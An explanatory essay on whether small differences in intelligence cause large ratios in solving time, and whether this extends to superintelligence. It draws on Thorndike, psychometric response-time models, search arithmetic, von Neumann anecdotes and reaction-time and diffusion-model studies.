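# Whether small differences in intelligence make large differences in solving time, and whether the gap extends to superintelligence

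## The question and what would count as an answer

Suppose one person solves a problem correctly in an hour and another needs a week. The solving time is the time from receiving a problem to having a correct solution, and the time ratio is one solver's time divided by another's on the same problem. Here the ratio is 168 if the week means seven full days, or about 40 if it means a working week. Some writers conclude from cases like this that if a modest difference in intelligence lets one person outpace another by so much, a machine only slightly more intelligent than the best human thinkers should outpace them by a similar or larger factor. Whether they are right matters a good deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization.

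The argument combines three claims.

1. Small differences in ability produce large time ratios. Ability here means whatever determines which problems a solver can solve and how reliably, and observers can only infer it from results.
2. Cognitive speed is the cause. The quicker solver's mind carries out elementary mental steps at a higher rate.
3. The pattern continues above the human range, so that a machine a little beyond the best humans gains on them as they gain on everyone else.

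None of these follows from the others. For example, a large ratio in solving time can arise without any difference in cognitive speed. Suppose two solvers add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each does one arithmetic operation every five seconds. The first adds the numbers in order, which takes 99 additions and a little over eight minutes. The second notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each sum to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on), so a single multiplication gives the answer. This takes five seconds plus however long it took to notice the pairs.

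If the sum runs to a million, the solver who adds in order needs about 58 days without sleep, while the solver who uses the shortcut still needs only one multiplication, though a slightly more tedious one. The ratio between their times has grown several thousandfold, even though neither person has changed. A time ratio depends on the problem as well as the two solvers, so quoting one without describing the problem leaves out much of the information.

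Cognitive speed could also be the true cause of small differences in solving time. If one person thought 30 percent faster than another and they were otherwise identical, a problem that took the faster person an hour would take the slower person 78 minutes, so a speed difference of that size could not explain a gap between an hour and a week.

Popular accounts often draw the step beyond humans as a line running from the "village idiot" through Einstein and onward. The same sum shows how that step could fail. A person who has found the pairing trick has almost no time left to save, and a vastly abler solver would still have to do the multiplication. The relation between ability and time could equally continue unchanged far above the human range, but with each increment of ability saving a few percent of the time. The conclusion about machines might be right even if all three claims were wrong,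 since a computer could outpace people through fast hardware alone.

### Speed, number of steps, and eventual success

A little algebra keeps these possibilities apart. *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a paper on how long children take to answer test questions, describes a model borrowed from physics in which processing speed equals mental labour divided by time. Write *N* for the number of elementary steps a solver takes on a problem and *v* for the number of steps per hour. Turned around, the model gives the solving time:

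*T = N / v*

For two solvers A and B, the time ratio is then

*T_B / T_A = (N_B / N_A) × (v_A / v_B)*

Solving times may differ by a factor of 168 because one solver takes each step 168 times as fast, because it takes 1/168 as many steps, or because it is one and a half times as fast and takes 1/112 as many steps. Measuring only the total times gives the product of the speed and step ratios, but not either ratio separately. The number of steps, *N*, includes dead ends and repeated checks, so starting in the wrong direction can add days to a person's solving time.

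Psychologists call something close to *v* "mental speed". The meta-analysis *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* describes it as the ability to encode, transform and retrieve information quickly, and also includes attention and ease of perception. Researchers usually estimate it from tasks so simple that they leave hardly any choice of route, such as reaction-time tests. But nobody can observe the individual steps. An expert may recognize at a glance a pattern that a beginner assembles from ten parts. One researcher could describe this as one step in place of ten, another as ten steps done very fast, and timing the expert would not show which description is right. The claim that speed is the cause therefore means little until its defender says what counts as an elementary step.

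The slower person may also never solve the problem, in which case there is no solving time and the ratio has no value. The psychologist Edward Thorndike and colleagues (1926) built their scheme around this point in *The Measurement of Intelligence*. They defined a task's difficulty on the condition that people get so much time that more would not increase the number who succeed. A task is then harder the fewer people succeed at it, provided that those who succeed stand higher in intellect than those who fail. The time condition stops a task from counting as hard merely because it is long. They knew that it can only be approximated in practice. They remarked that nobody should leave children for ten hours over a sentence with missing words just because one child in ten thousand might complete it in the tenth hour.

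To show what a full measurement would look like, they drew a sheet with one square for each of 320 imaginary tasks, sixteen at each of twenty levels of difficulty. Each square holds the time a person needs to do the task, or is shaded if the person can't do it. The time ratio between two people exists only for tasks that both can do. When only one of them can do a task, a ratio of times can't express the difference between them.

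Researchers who collect such data can therefore go wrong in two ways. If they keep only the problems that both people solved, they discard the cases in which ability made the difference between success and failure. If they stop everyone at a time limit and record that limit as the solving time of those who failed, the ratio they get depends on the limit. With a two-hour limit, someone who needs an hour and someone who needs a week appear to differ by a factor of two. Thorndike and colleagues also complained that the tests of their day mixed together the time people spent on right answers, on wrong answers and on questions they looked at but skipped. They wanted the speed of successes kept separate from the speed of failures.

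### Thorndike's theorem

Thorndike and colleagues distinguished level (how hard a task someone can do), range (how many tasks at a given level) and speed, and stated a theorem for each. In Theorem III, on speed, they wrote that, other things being equal, if intellect A can do as many tasks at each level as intellect B, "but in a less time, intellect A is better." They immediately added that "better" may be replaced by "quicker", to avoid appearing to assume that speed can be weighed against level or range. Later summaries can omit this qualification. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* credits Thorndike with the view that, of two people who answer the same items correctly, the quicker has the greater intelligence. Thorndike and colleagues do consider that principle in their book, but they say that it would certainly not pass as an axiom.

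The theorem gives only an order, ranking A above B whether A finishes a second or six days sooner. It also applies only to people who succeed equally often at every level, which excludes most pairs anyone would want to compare. Elsewhere the book offers a looser generalization, that if A can do harder things than B, A will by and large also be faster at the things B can do. This is the direction the first of the three claims requires, but the generalization doesn't specify how much faster A will be.

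Thorndike and colleagues did not think speed very important, because other people can make up for a lack of it. If the best available intellect does ten tasks a minute and the work calls for twenty, an employer can hire five ordinary people who do two a minute each. But hiring more people doesn't help with tasks that are too hard for the best available intellect. Thorndike and colleagues thought a million dollars a day would be a cheap wage for an intellect from Mars that could learn to prevent war as easily as Edward Jenner learned to prevent smallpox. Hiring more people can make up for slowness on many short, separate tasks. But the hour and the week are times on a single problem, and hiring works much less well for a long problem in which each step has to wait for the one before, because five slow solvers may take as long as one.

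### Why IQ points do not give ratios

Hours and IQ points are different kinds of number. Time has a true zero, so it allows ratios. A week is 168 times as long as an hour in any unit. Scientists call this kind of scale a ratio scale, and *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* gives the non-arbitrary zero as its distinguishing mark. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is ten degrees more than 10 degrees, but it is not twice as hot. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things measured.

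The zero of an IQ scale depends on convention. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points. They could as well have set the average at 1,000 and kept the 15. Two people who now score 140 and 70 would then score 1,040 and 970, and the ratio of their scores would fall from 2 to about 1.07, although neither person had changed. RIOT IQ, which sells an IQ test, warns in *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025) that someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as someone with 70. Thorndike's group had made the same complaint about the Army Alpha, the group test that the US Army gave to recruits in the First World War. They argued that a score of 100 on it did not show twice the ability of a score of 50, and that no one could say whether the intellect of an average twelve-year-old was one and a quarter times, twice or ten times that of a six-year-old.

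Sources disagree about whether even the steps between IQ scores are equal. RIOT IQ treats the scores as numbers that can be averaged. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, doubts that test scores measure a quantity at all, and draws support from Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon. Binet wrote that the scale does not properly measure intelligence but gives "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined that phrase and wrote "meaning?" Michell takes it to mean that the steps up the hierarchy may differ from one another in kind. He gives the example of prisons, where one may be more secure than another, and a third more secure still, because of quite different features each time.

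If Michell is right, then "a small difference in ability" has no fixed size, and calling a machine "slightly abler" than the best human is vaguer still. The first claim can still be made in a more modest form, with the gap in ability stated by rank or in standard deviations and the gap in time as a ratio. The claim is then that, among a given group of people solving a given kind of problem at a given rate of success, those one standard deviation higher in ability finish in one *k*-th of the time. Evidence could supply the value of *k*. One standard deviation takes a person from the middle of the population to a place above about 84 in 100, and whether that counts as small is partly a matter of taste.

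The measure of ability must not already include speed. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* traces the larger role of speed in testing to the arrival of group tests in the mid-1910s, and suggests that the motive was efficiency more than theory. Quick people score higher on a timed test partly because the scoring rewards speed. If a researcher then finds that high scorers solve similar problems quickly, part of that result comes from the time limit on the original test. A fair test of the claim measures ability with untimed tests, or with problems unlike the ones it times.

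### Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence

The same two ways of being better at a problem appear in the terms used for machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a human mind can do, but faster by something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, on fast hardware. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain, and do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day if it ran a million times as fast. In the formula, *v* rises and *N* stays the same, so the time ratio is the same on every problem that requires only thought.

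A quality superintelligence, by contrast, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that the concept is murky and explains it through animals. Such a mind would be at least as far above ours in intelligence as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He thinks that lack of speed does not fully explain these animals' limits, and that an elephant's brain probably has more raw computing power than a human one. He expects quality to help most with problems that have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that can be checked separately. He thinks some of these problems would, for all practical purposes, be beyond the direct reach of a mind that was merely fast.

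This second kind of improvement differs from even an enormous increase in speed, although a patient person with enough paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Somebody has to find the procedure first, and a person adding up a million numbers may never look for a shortcut. Even where patience would eventually succeed, a faster mind shortens the time for every purely mental problem by the same factor, while a better method may cut one problem from centuries to minutes and not help with the next.

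Direct experience is little help with either kind because, as Bostrom notes, nobody has met human-level minds that differ significantly in clock speed, or any intelligence of higher quality than the top of the present human range. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares the ways a mind could improve to the ways a baker could, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster. It is much less obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a factor, or how the time for such a search would vary with IQ. The argument from the hour and the week depends on knowing how time varies with ability, since it infers a ratio of solving times from a small difference in ability.

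## Models of how ability turns into solving time

If one person solves a problem in an hour and another takes a week, quite different models of ability can explain that single comparison equally well. The models predict different results when the same two people try a harder problem. If the quicker person only thinks faster, the ratio of their times should stay the same. If she also chooses her steps better, the ratio should grow. If the slower person lacks something the harder problem requires, he will never solve it, so the ratio will be undefined.

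### A faster mind

The simplest account is the formula *T = N / v* with *N* fixed by the problem, so that people differ only in speed. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, writes it in logarithms, as a subtraction:

*ln T = β − τ*

Here *β* is the amount of work a question requires and *τ* is the person's speed, both on a logarithmic scale. When two people answer the same question, *β* cancels, so the ratio of their times is the same whether the question is a short sum or a long proof.

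Like Thorndike's group, van der Linden separates the length of a task from its difficulty. He compares adding 375 and 229 with adding those two numbers plus 58 and 79. Someone who takes 13 seconds on the longer sum may well have worked faster than someone who takes 9 seconds on the shorter one. The longer sum requires more work but is hardly more difficult, because anyone who can add three-digit numbers can also add two shorter ones.

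The psychologist E. E. Roskam built speed into a formula for the chance of success. Test theorists usually let that chance depend on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Roskam replaced ability with "mental speed times processing time". As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Three-Parameter Logistic Model With Time Effect*, write his model, the chance *P* of a correct answer after time *t* is

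*P = θt / (θt + δ)*

where *θ* is the person's ability and *δ* the difficulty of the question. Zhang and colleagues call *θ* an ability, but it behaves as a speed, since doubling it has exactly the same effect as doubling the time.

To get a solving time out of the formula, suppose that each person works until the chance of being right reaches some fixed level *P*. Rearranging gives

*t = (δ / θ) × P / (1 − P)*

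For two people who aim at the same *P* on the same question, the time ratio depends only on *θ* and equals *θ_A / θ_B*. If their values of ln *θ* differ by 1, the ratio is *e*, or about 2.7, and if they differ by 3, it is *e*³, or about 20. With a ratio of 20, the less able person needs two hours for an even chance of success on a question where the abler person needs six minutes, and 20 hours where she needs one. Aiming for a higher *P* doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies both times by the same factor, which is nine for a 90 percent chance compared with an even chance.

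A ratio of 168 requires a difference of about 5.1 in ln *θ*, and the working-week ratio of 40 requires 3.7. Whether such differences are common depends on how widely ln *θ* varies among people, which the formula does not specify. A unit of ln *θ* is not a standard deviation, and the model does not relate it to IQ points.

A constant ratio of solving times can produce a gap in test scores that varies with difficulty. Suppose the two people whose times differ by a factor of 20 are given equal time. On a question that the abler person has a 50 percent chance of solving, the other has about a 5 percent chance. On a much easier question, where her chance is 99 percent, his is about 83 percent. An examiner who looked only at scores might conclude that her advantage grows on harder questions, although in this model she is 20 times as fast on every question.

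In this model, *P* approaches 1 as *t* grows, however large *δ* is, so anyone could solve any problem by working long enough. This limitation matters for the hour and the week. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models of this type suit only speeded tests, in which the questions are easy enough that almost everyone would get them right with unlimited time.

### Fewer and better steps

A better solver may also need fewer steps. The software engineer Steve Newman describes such a model in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*. A person breaks a complex task into smaller and smaller subtasks until each takes only one intuitive step. A weaker programmer may plan twice as many steps and take twice as long over each one. The project then takes four times as long, although either weakness alone would only have doubled the time. The physicist William Shockley similarly multiplied separate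 abilities together to explain differences in scientists' output.

Newman adds that on large projects the effects compound over many more than two levels. The total effect depends on the number of levels and the size of the difference at each one. An hour of work at five seconds a step contains 720 steps, roughly the number a planner gets by splitting a task into three parts, each of those into three more, and so on for six levels (3⁶ = 729). If a weaker planner makes twice as many parts at every level and takes twice as long over each step, he needs 2⁷, or 128, times as long, which turns the hour into more than five days. If he makes only 20 percent more parts at every level and takes only 20 percent longer over each step, he needs 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, times as long.

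So compounding can produce a gap as large as the one between an hour and a week, but on a problem of that length it requires roughly a doubling at every level. The calculation assumes that the weaker planner is equally wasteful throughout. Someone who makes a clumsy outline but then handles each part efficiently loses far less time.

A small difference in reliability can also make a large difference in solving time when mistakes stay hidden. Suppose one person gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent, and neither can detect a mistake until the end, when they have to start again. On a problem of ten steps, the first needs 1.1 attempts on average and the second 1.7, a ratio of about 1.5. On a problem of a hundred steps, they need 2.7 and 169 attempts, a ratio of about 62. But if both can check each step as they go and repeat only the faulty ones, the ratio is only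 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, however long the problem is.

The steepest growth comes from search. Imagine that a solution is a chain of correct choices, and that at each point several continuations look promising. The solver can rule out a wrong one only by following it to the end, much as a chess player works through moves and replies. With *b* live options at each of *d* points, there are *b^d* chains to try. Let one solver see three live options at each point, and let a slightly better judge dismiss some of the bad ones at a glance, leaving an average of 2.5. The ratio of their work is

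*(3 / 2.5)^d = 1.2^d*

At depth 5 the weaker judge has about 2.5 times as much work as the stronger one, and at depth 20 about 38 times as much. The ratio grows with depth even though neither person's ability changes and both may examine chains at the same speed.

At one chain a second, the better judge would need almost three years to go through all her chains at depth 20, and the weaker one 110 years. People don't solve problems that way, so nobody would ever observe that ratio. A more informative comparison fixes the better judge's time at an hour, which lets her search to a depth of about nine. The weaker judge then needs about five hours for the same problem. For him to need a week at the same pace while she still needs an hour, she would have to see about two live options wherever he sees three. That is a large difference in judgment, though it would be hard to notice in conversation.

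The same arithmetic implies that, at any depth, the number of chains the weaker judge must try is roughly the better judge's number raised to the power 1.2. If a researcher plots the logarithm of the weaker judge's time against the logarithm of the better judge's, with one point per problem, this difference in judgment gives a line of slope 1.2, whereas a pure difference in speed gives a slope of 1.

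Good judgment may take time. If the better judge spends three times as long on each chain as the weaker one, she is slower than he is at depth 5, matches his speed near depth 6, and is about 13 times as fast at depth 20. A test made up of simple problems would then rank the weaker judge above the better one.

### A missing capacity

Some people will never solve some problems, however much time they have. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a primary school pupil with a college mathematics problem, who can get it right only by guessing. In their model, a person's chance of success has a maximum that depends on how the person's ability compares with the question's difficulty. More time brings the chance closer to that maximum.

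The consequences for solving times are easier to see in a simplified version. Leave out guessing, set the model's other adjustable constants to their plainest values, and suppose that people spend an hour on a typical question. The chance of success after *t* hours is then

*P = 1 / (1 + E + 1/t)*, where *E = e^(−1.7 × (ability − difficulty))*

When a person's ability equals the difficulty, *E* = 1, and their chance of solving the problem approaches one half over time but never reaches it. A person whose ability exceeds the difficulty reaches an even chance after 1 / (1 − *E*) hours.

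| Ability minus difficulty | Time to reach an even chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 0.1 | 6.4 hours |
| 0.01 | 59 hours |
| 0 or less | never |

Close to the threshold, tiny differences in ability produce enormous ratios in solving time. A person who is 0.0035 above it needs about a week. Even large differences in ability barely change the solving time for people far above the threshold. Someone at 1 takes 73 minutes, and no increase in ability could save more than 13 of them, because the model includes a minimum time for everyone.

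If this is why one person takes an hour and another takes a week, the gap doesn't imply that a more able machine would be much faster still. The slower person took a week because he was near the limit of what he could do, and the faster person's hour may already be close to the minimum. Zhang and colleagues designed their formula for examination questions, and it is not evidence about how long a hard research problem must take. But it does show that one person can be enormously faster than another even when ability beyond theirs would save almost no more time.

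The psychologist L. L. Thurstone separated speed from ability in 1937. As van der Linden reports, Thurstone defined speed as the number of tasks a person completes in a unit of time, and ability as the difficulty at which the person has an even chance of success given infinite time. Experimenters can't offer infinite time, so *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* describes a model that assigns each person a "power time" on each question, which is the time they would take to answer correctly if nothing cut the work short. When someone answers correctly, the power time is the recorded time. When someone gives up, the power time is longer than the recorded time if they would eventually have succeeded, and infinite if they never would have. A single failure doesn't show which is true, since a person who abandons a problem after a week may have been a day away from the answer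 or may have had no prospect of finding it.

### The fly and the bicycles

All of these differences can arise in solving one well-known puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour. A fly travels from one front wheel to the other at 15 miles an hour, turns back at once, and keeps flying between them until the wheels meet. How far does it fly in total?

The long way is to add up the legs of the fly's trip. The fly and the oncoming bicycle approach each other at 25 miles an hour, so the first leg is 12 miles. By then the bicycles are 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original 20, so each leg is a fifth as long as the one before. The total is 12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …), which equals 12 × 5/4, or 15 miles. The short way is to ignore the turns and use the total time. The bicycles meet after an hour, and the fly covers 15 miles in that time.

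If two people both use the long method and one writes twice as fast, that person solves this puzzle, and any similar one, in half the time. Seeing a shorter method reduces the number of steps, which Newman counts as five for the long method and as few as two for the shortest. He also points out that the fifth step needs the formula for the series. A person who doesn't know it has to derive it, which takes much longer, and someone with too little mathematics may not manage to. Patience can partly make up for not knowing the formula. Adding up the first seven legs by hand brings the total to within about a foot of 15 miles, and most people would then guess the answer, though they couldn't prove it.

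The shortcut loses its advantage if the puzzle changes slightly. In *The Beauty of Simultaneous Equations*, Smyth (2023) uses trains 90 miles apart that travel at 50 and 40 miles an hour, with a fly that does 60, and then adds a wind of 2 miles an hour behind the first train. The trains still meet after an hour. Someone who knew only the shortcut would add the wind to the fly's speed and finish first, with a wrong answer of 62 miles. The correct answer is 61.6 miles, because the fly gains from the wind in one direction and loses in the other. Smyth gets it from a pair of simultaneous equations, but summing the series also works.

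The puzzle owes much of its fame to a story about the mathematician John von Neumann. In the version his former assistant Paul Halmos tells in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973), von Neumann answered instantly. The disappointed questioner said he must have heard the trick before. "What trick?" von Neumann replied, "all I did was sum the infinite series."

The story is hard to rely on. Halmos warns that many of the von Neumann stories he repeats are "undocumented and unverifiable", though he says even the invented ones reveal something about the man. The details also vary between tellings. Smyth, who introduces the tale with "the story goes", uses trains, other numbers and a pause of a couple of seconds. In daviddarling.info's *Fly Between Trains Problem*, the trains start 200 miles apart. One fairly close witness is the physicist Eugene Wigner, a friend of von Neumann's, who names the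 questioner as the physicist Max Born in footage linked from Futility Closet's *The Hard Way* (2020). Even if the exchange took place as Wigner tells it, von Neumann may have been joking.

The story doesn't show whether the solver thought faster or knew more. Taken at face value, he used the longer method and finished as soon as anyone using the short one, which would be a case of raw speed. Newman admits he is unsure what this implies for his own theory of compounding talent. Alternatively, a mathematician who has summed thousands of geometric series may not go through five steps. He may see a first term of 12 and a ratio of one fifth and know the total, which makes the long method about as short as the other.

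Another of Halmos's stories is closer to a test because it involves several problems of increasing difficulty. A young scientist at the US Army's weapons-testing site in Aberdeen had to evaluate a complicated expression. The first case took him ten minutes, the second an hour with pencil and paper, and the third half a day with a desk calculator. Von Neumann, working in his head, took about a minute on the first and several minutes on the third. He was about 10 times faster on the easiest case and perhaps 50 times faster on the hardest, an increase we would expect if he used better steps and didn't just work faster. Halmos's warning applies to this story too, which is about a practical joke in which the young man called out each answer just before von Neumann reached it.

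### Small gaps, large gaps and the choice of units

One objection to asking how much ability matters is that the answer depends on the units used to measure intelligence. Suppose one person holds that Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than an ordinary physicist but that results in physics are extremely sensitive to intelligence, while another holds that he was vastly more intelligent and that results are proportional to intelligence. No observation could decide between them, because they hold the same theory in different units.

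In Roskam's formula, solving time is inversely proportional to ability *θ*, so a person who solves problems 20 times as fast as another has 20 times the ability. If ability is measured by ln *θ* instead, the same two people might score 7 and 10, a modest gap that corresponds to the same 20-fold difference in speed. Both scales give the same solving times on every problem, so the claim that small differences in ability have large effects is partly a claim about the scale.

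The choice of scale greatly changes predictions for solvers abler than anyone in the data. Suppose *θ* is 1 for an ordinary solver and 20 for the best one, and a machine is as far above the best solver as the best is above the ordinary one. If distance means a difference in ln *θ*, the machine has a *θ* of 400 and is 20 times as fast as the best human. If it means a difference in *θ*, the machine has a *θ* of 39 and is not quite twice as fast. Both scales fit the human data perfectly, so we cannot infer a machine's solving times from the claim that it is "slightly abler" without knowing which scale the claim uses.

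The objection does not apply to solving times, which have a true zero. If one person takes 20 times as long as another on a certain problem, that ratio is the same on any scale of ability. The way the ratio changes as problems get harder does not depend on the ability scale either, if difficulty is measured separately, such as by the time the quicker person needs. The slower person's log times can therefore be plotted against the quicker person's without an ability scale. A slope of 1 suggests a difference in speed, and a steeper slope suggests that the quicker person takes better steps. Problems that only one of them can solve leave gaps in the plot. The accounts predict different plots, so data could count against them.

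The data are hard to collect because different people solve different questions. Van der Linden reports the results of two college students on fifteen questions from a test of quantitative and scientific proficiency. One got seven right and the other eight, but they had only three correct answers in common. On those three questions, the student who got eight right took 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9 times as long as the other. The remaining twelve questions give no time ratio, and three points are far too few to fit a slope.

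Each test taker can also work faster at the cost of more mistakes, as Van der Linden stresses, so comparing two people's times means little unless they are about equally likely to be right. A researcher can measure this trade-off only by making the same person hurry or slow down, because comparing hasty people with careful ones mixes the trade-off with differences in ability. *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance* separates processing speed on simple perceptual tasks from the time people spend on hard questions by sustaining attention and effort, so taking a long time on a hard question may be a sign of persistence.

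Many people stop trying on the hardest questions. *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response* analyzes the answers of 5,929 people to a 75-question mathematics test for college placement. They spent the most time on questions they had about a 50% chance of answering correctly, and less on those that were far too easy or far too hard for them. Their times on the far-too-hard questions mostly reflect how soon they moved on, so comparing times without accounting for this would make the weakest people look quick.

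With enough people and a record of which answers were right, researchers can allow for much of this. *Faster ≠ Smarter* tested 514 Czech schoolchildren, about ten years old on average, on 29 balancing puzzles without a time limit. It estimated each child's ability and each puzzle's difficulty from the answers alone, then compared these estimates with the times. Ability predicted time only on moderately or very difficult puzzles that the children got wrong, and there the abler children were slower. A constant advantage in speed would have shown up most clearly on the correct answers. These were short puzzles for children, though, and the result may not carry over to problems that occupy adults for days.

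## Laboratory tests of speed and of hard problems

Francis Galton, who pioneered the measurement of human differences in the late nineteenth century, expected people with greater mental ability to react faster. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020) recount in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* that his measurements were too imprecise and his statistics too crude to show any link. Later experimenters with better timers did find one, but its size limits how much raw speed could explain the gap between solving a problem in an hour and solving it in a week.

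### Reaction times

In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) timed 2,196 people from the Glasgow area on a small device with a screen and five buttons. In the simple task, each person rested a finger on one button and pressed it as soon as a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they rested two fingers of each hand on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. Everyone also took a 65-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Der and Deary separately analyzed three groups, aged about 30, 50 and 69. Reactions slow and test scores fall with age, so pooling the groups makes the link between speed and score look stronger than it is among people of the same age.

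In every group, people with higher test scores reacted faster. The correlations between score and reaction time ran from −0.27 to −0.32 for the simple task and from −0.44 to −0.53 for the four-choice task. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying its size by the standard deviation of the reaction times gives the average difference in milliseconds that goes with one standard deviation in test scores. At age 30, the average four-choice time was 539 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72. People who scored one standard deviation higher were therefore faster by an average of 0.44 × 72, or about 32 milliseconds, which is 6 percent of the average time. The same calculation for all three groups gives these results:

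| Age and task | Average time (ms) | SD (ms) | Correlation with ability | Time saved per SD of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, simple | 290 | 74 | −0.27 | 20 ms (7%) |
| 30, four-choice | 539 | 72 | −0.44 | 32 ms (6%) |
| 50, simple | 318 | 97 | −0.30 | 29 ms (9%) |
| 50, four-choice | 623 | 93 | −0.47 | 44 ms (7%) |
| 69, simple | 354 | 112 | −0.32 | 36 ms (10%) |
| 69, four-choice | 729 | 105 | −0.53 | 56 ms (8%) |

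The percentages for the simple task are less trustworthy than the others because some people with low scores react very slowly and pull the average time up. Der and Deary found that the link between score and reaction time was steeper among low scorers than among high scorers, and that hardly anyone's average was much below 200 milliseconds. On the four-choice task, the link was much closer to a straight line.

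On these figures, a 30-year-old three standard deviations above average in ability (about one person in 740 reaches this level) would take 444 milliseconds where the average person takes 539, a ratio of 1.2. At 6 percent per standard deviation, two people would have to be more than 80 standard deviations apart to reach a ratio of 168. A stronger correlation wouldn't raise the ratio much, because reaction times don't vary enough. A 30-year-old two standard deviations faster than average takes about 395 milliseconds and one two standard deviations slower takes about 683, a ratio of 1.7, whatever the cause of the difference.

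The ratios are so small partly because each reaction time includes seeing the digit and moving a finger. The simple task, which requires much the same seeing and pressing but no choice, took 290 milliseconds. Subtracting that from 539 leaves 249 milliseconds for choosing. If the whole 32-millisecond advantage came from choosing, it would be 13 percent per standard deviation. This estimate is generous, since abler people were also faster on the simple task, but even at that rate a ratio of 168 would require about 40 standard deviations.

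Other studies have found links of similar strength. In 2008 the psychologists Sheppard and Vernon reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. Der and Deary summarize the correlations between reaction time and general intelligence (the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests) as ranging from −0.22 for simple reactions to −0.4 when there are eight choices. Even at −0.4, reaction time and intelligence share only 16 percent of their variance, so many able people react more slowly than many less able people.

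Adding choices to a task strengthens the link between intelligence and speed, but only up to a point. *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence* (Lerche, von Krause and colleagues, 2020) reports that the link grows from tasks of about 300 milliseconds to tasks of 500 to 900 milliseconds, then weakens on tasks that take more than 1,200. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of the view that intelligence rests on mental speed, suggested that people use more varied strategies on the longer tasks. If he was right, a little over a second is long enough for differences in strategy to obscure differences in speed.

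### Caution and the quality of evidence

A person can also react quickly by settling for less certainty. Lerche and colleagues tried to separate speed from caution in 125 people, who each did 18 tasks with two possible answers. Some tasks took about 0.6 seconds and others about 3 seconds. They used the diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. On average, the total moves toward the right answer at a speed called the drift rate, and the person responds when it reaches one of two thresholds. More cautious people set their thresholds farther apart. The model accounts separately for the time taken to see the problem and make the response.

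The model's equations show how caution can hide a difference in speed. Let *v* be the drift rate and *a* the distance between the thresholds, with the noise set at one unit and the total starting midway. The chance *P* of a correct answer and the average decision time *T* are then

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))*

*T = a(2P − 1) / 2v*

If two people have drift rates of 3.5 and 2 and both set their thresholds one unit apart, the first is right 97 percent of the time and takes 0.13 seconds on average. The second is right 88 percent of the time and takes 0.19 seconds, only 1.4 times as long. To be right 97 percent of the time too, the second person has to move the thresholds to 1.75 units apart, which raises the average time to 0.41 seconds. That is 3.1 times as long as the first person takes, and 3.1 is the square of 3.5/2. The ratio of their drift rates is squared for the same reason that a pollster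 needs four times as many interviews to halve the margin of error.

So a comparison of raw times can miss more than half of the difference between two people if the slower one also makes more mistakes. But as long as one person's drift rate stays at 1.75 times the other's, the ratio of their times at equal accuracy stays at 3.1 (1.75 squared), whether the decisions are easy or hard.

Drift rates predict intelligence much better than raw reaction times do. Lerche and colleagues found that people with high drift rates on one task tended to have them on the others, and that this shared factor was strongly related to general intelligence. Including the slower tasks improved the prediction beyond what the faster ones could provide. Schubert and Frischkorn cite correlations between 0.60 and 0.90 from several studies. They also describe an experiment that timed the brain's electrical responses on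 three tasks. The later responses, which are associated with evaluating what one has seen and choosing an answer, came sooner in more intelligent people, but the early responses, which are associated with seeing, did not. The timing of the later responses accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in intelligence.

The drift rate measures how fast the total moves toward the *correct* answer, so someone who takes in information very quickly, but includes irrelevant details along with the relevant ones, will have a low drift rate. *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) therefore disputes the description of the drift rate as a measure of processing speed, which psychologists have often used. Under that description, these results support the idea that intelligence is largely speed.

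Weigard and colleagues separated people's overall speed from their efficiency at picking out relevant evidence. In their model, the evidence for each answer builds up in its own counter, and the first counter to fill decides the response. Overall speed is the average rate of the counters, and efficiency is the difference between the right counter's rate and the wrong one's. The researchers applied the model to about 1,070 adults and more than 9,000 children aged nine or ten. In one task, participants saw a series of pictures and said whether each matched the picture two places before. Efficiency on that task accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in a broad score of cognitive ability, in adults and children alike, while speed accounted for less than 1 percent. When participants only had to compare each picture with a fixed target, efficiency accounted for 5 percent in adults and 15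 percent in children, and speed again accounted for almost none.

In the formula *T = N / v*, this kind of efficiency affects the number of steps, *N*, because a person who collects irrelevant evidence has to collect more evidence before deciding. If Weigard and colleagues are right, much of what psychologists have measured as speed comes from wasting fewer steps, even in decisions that take about a second. They acknowledge that their result depends on the counter model being a fair description of how people decide. The model did reproduce the participants' choices and times well.

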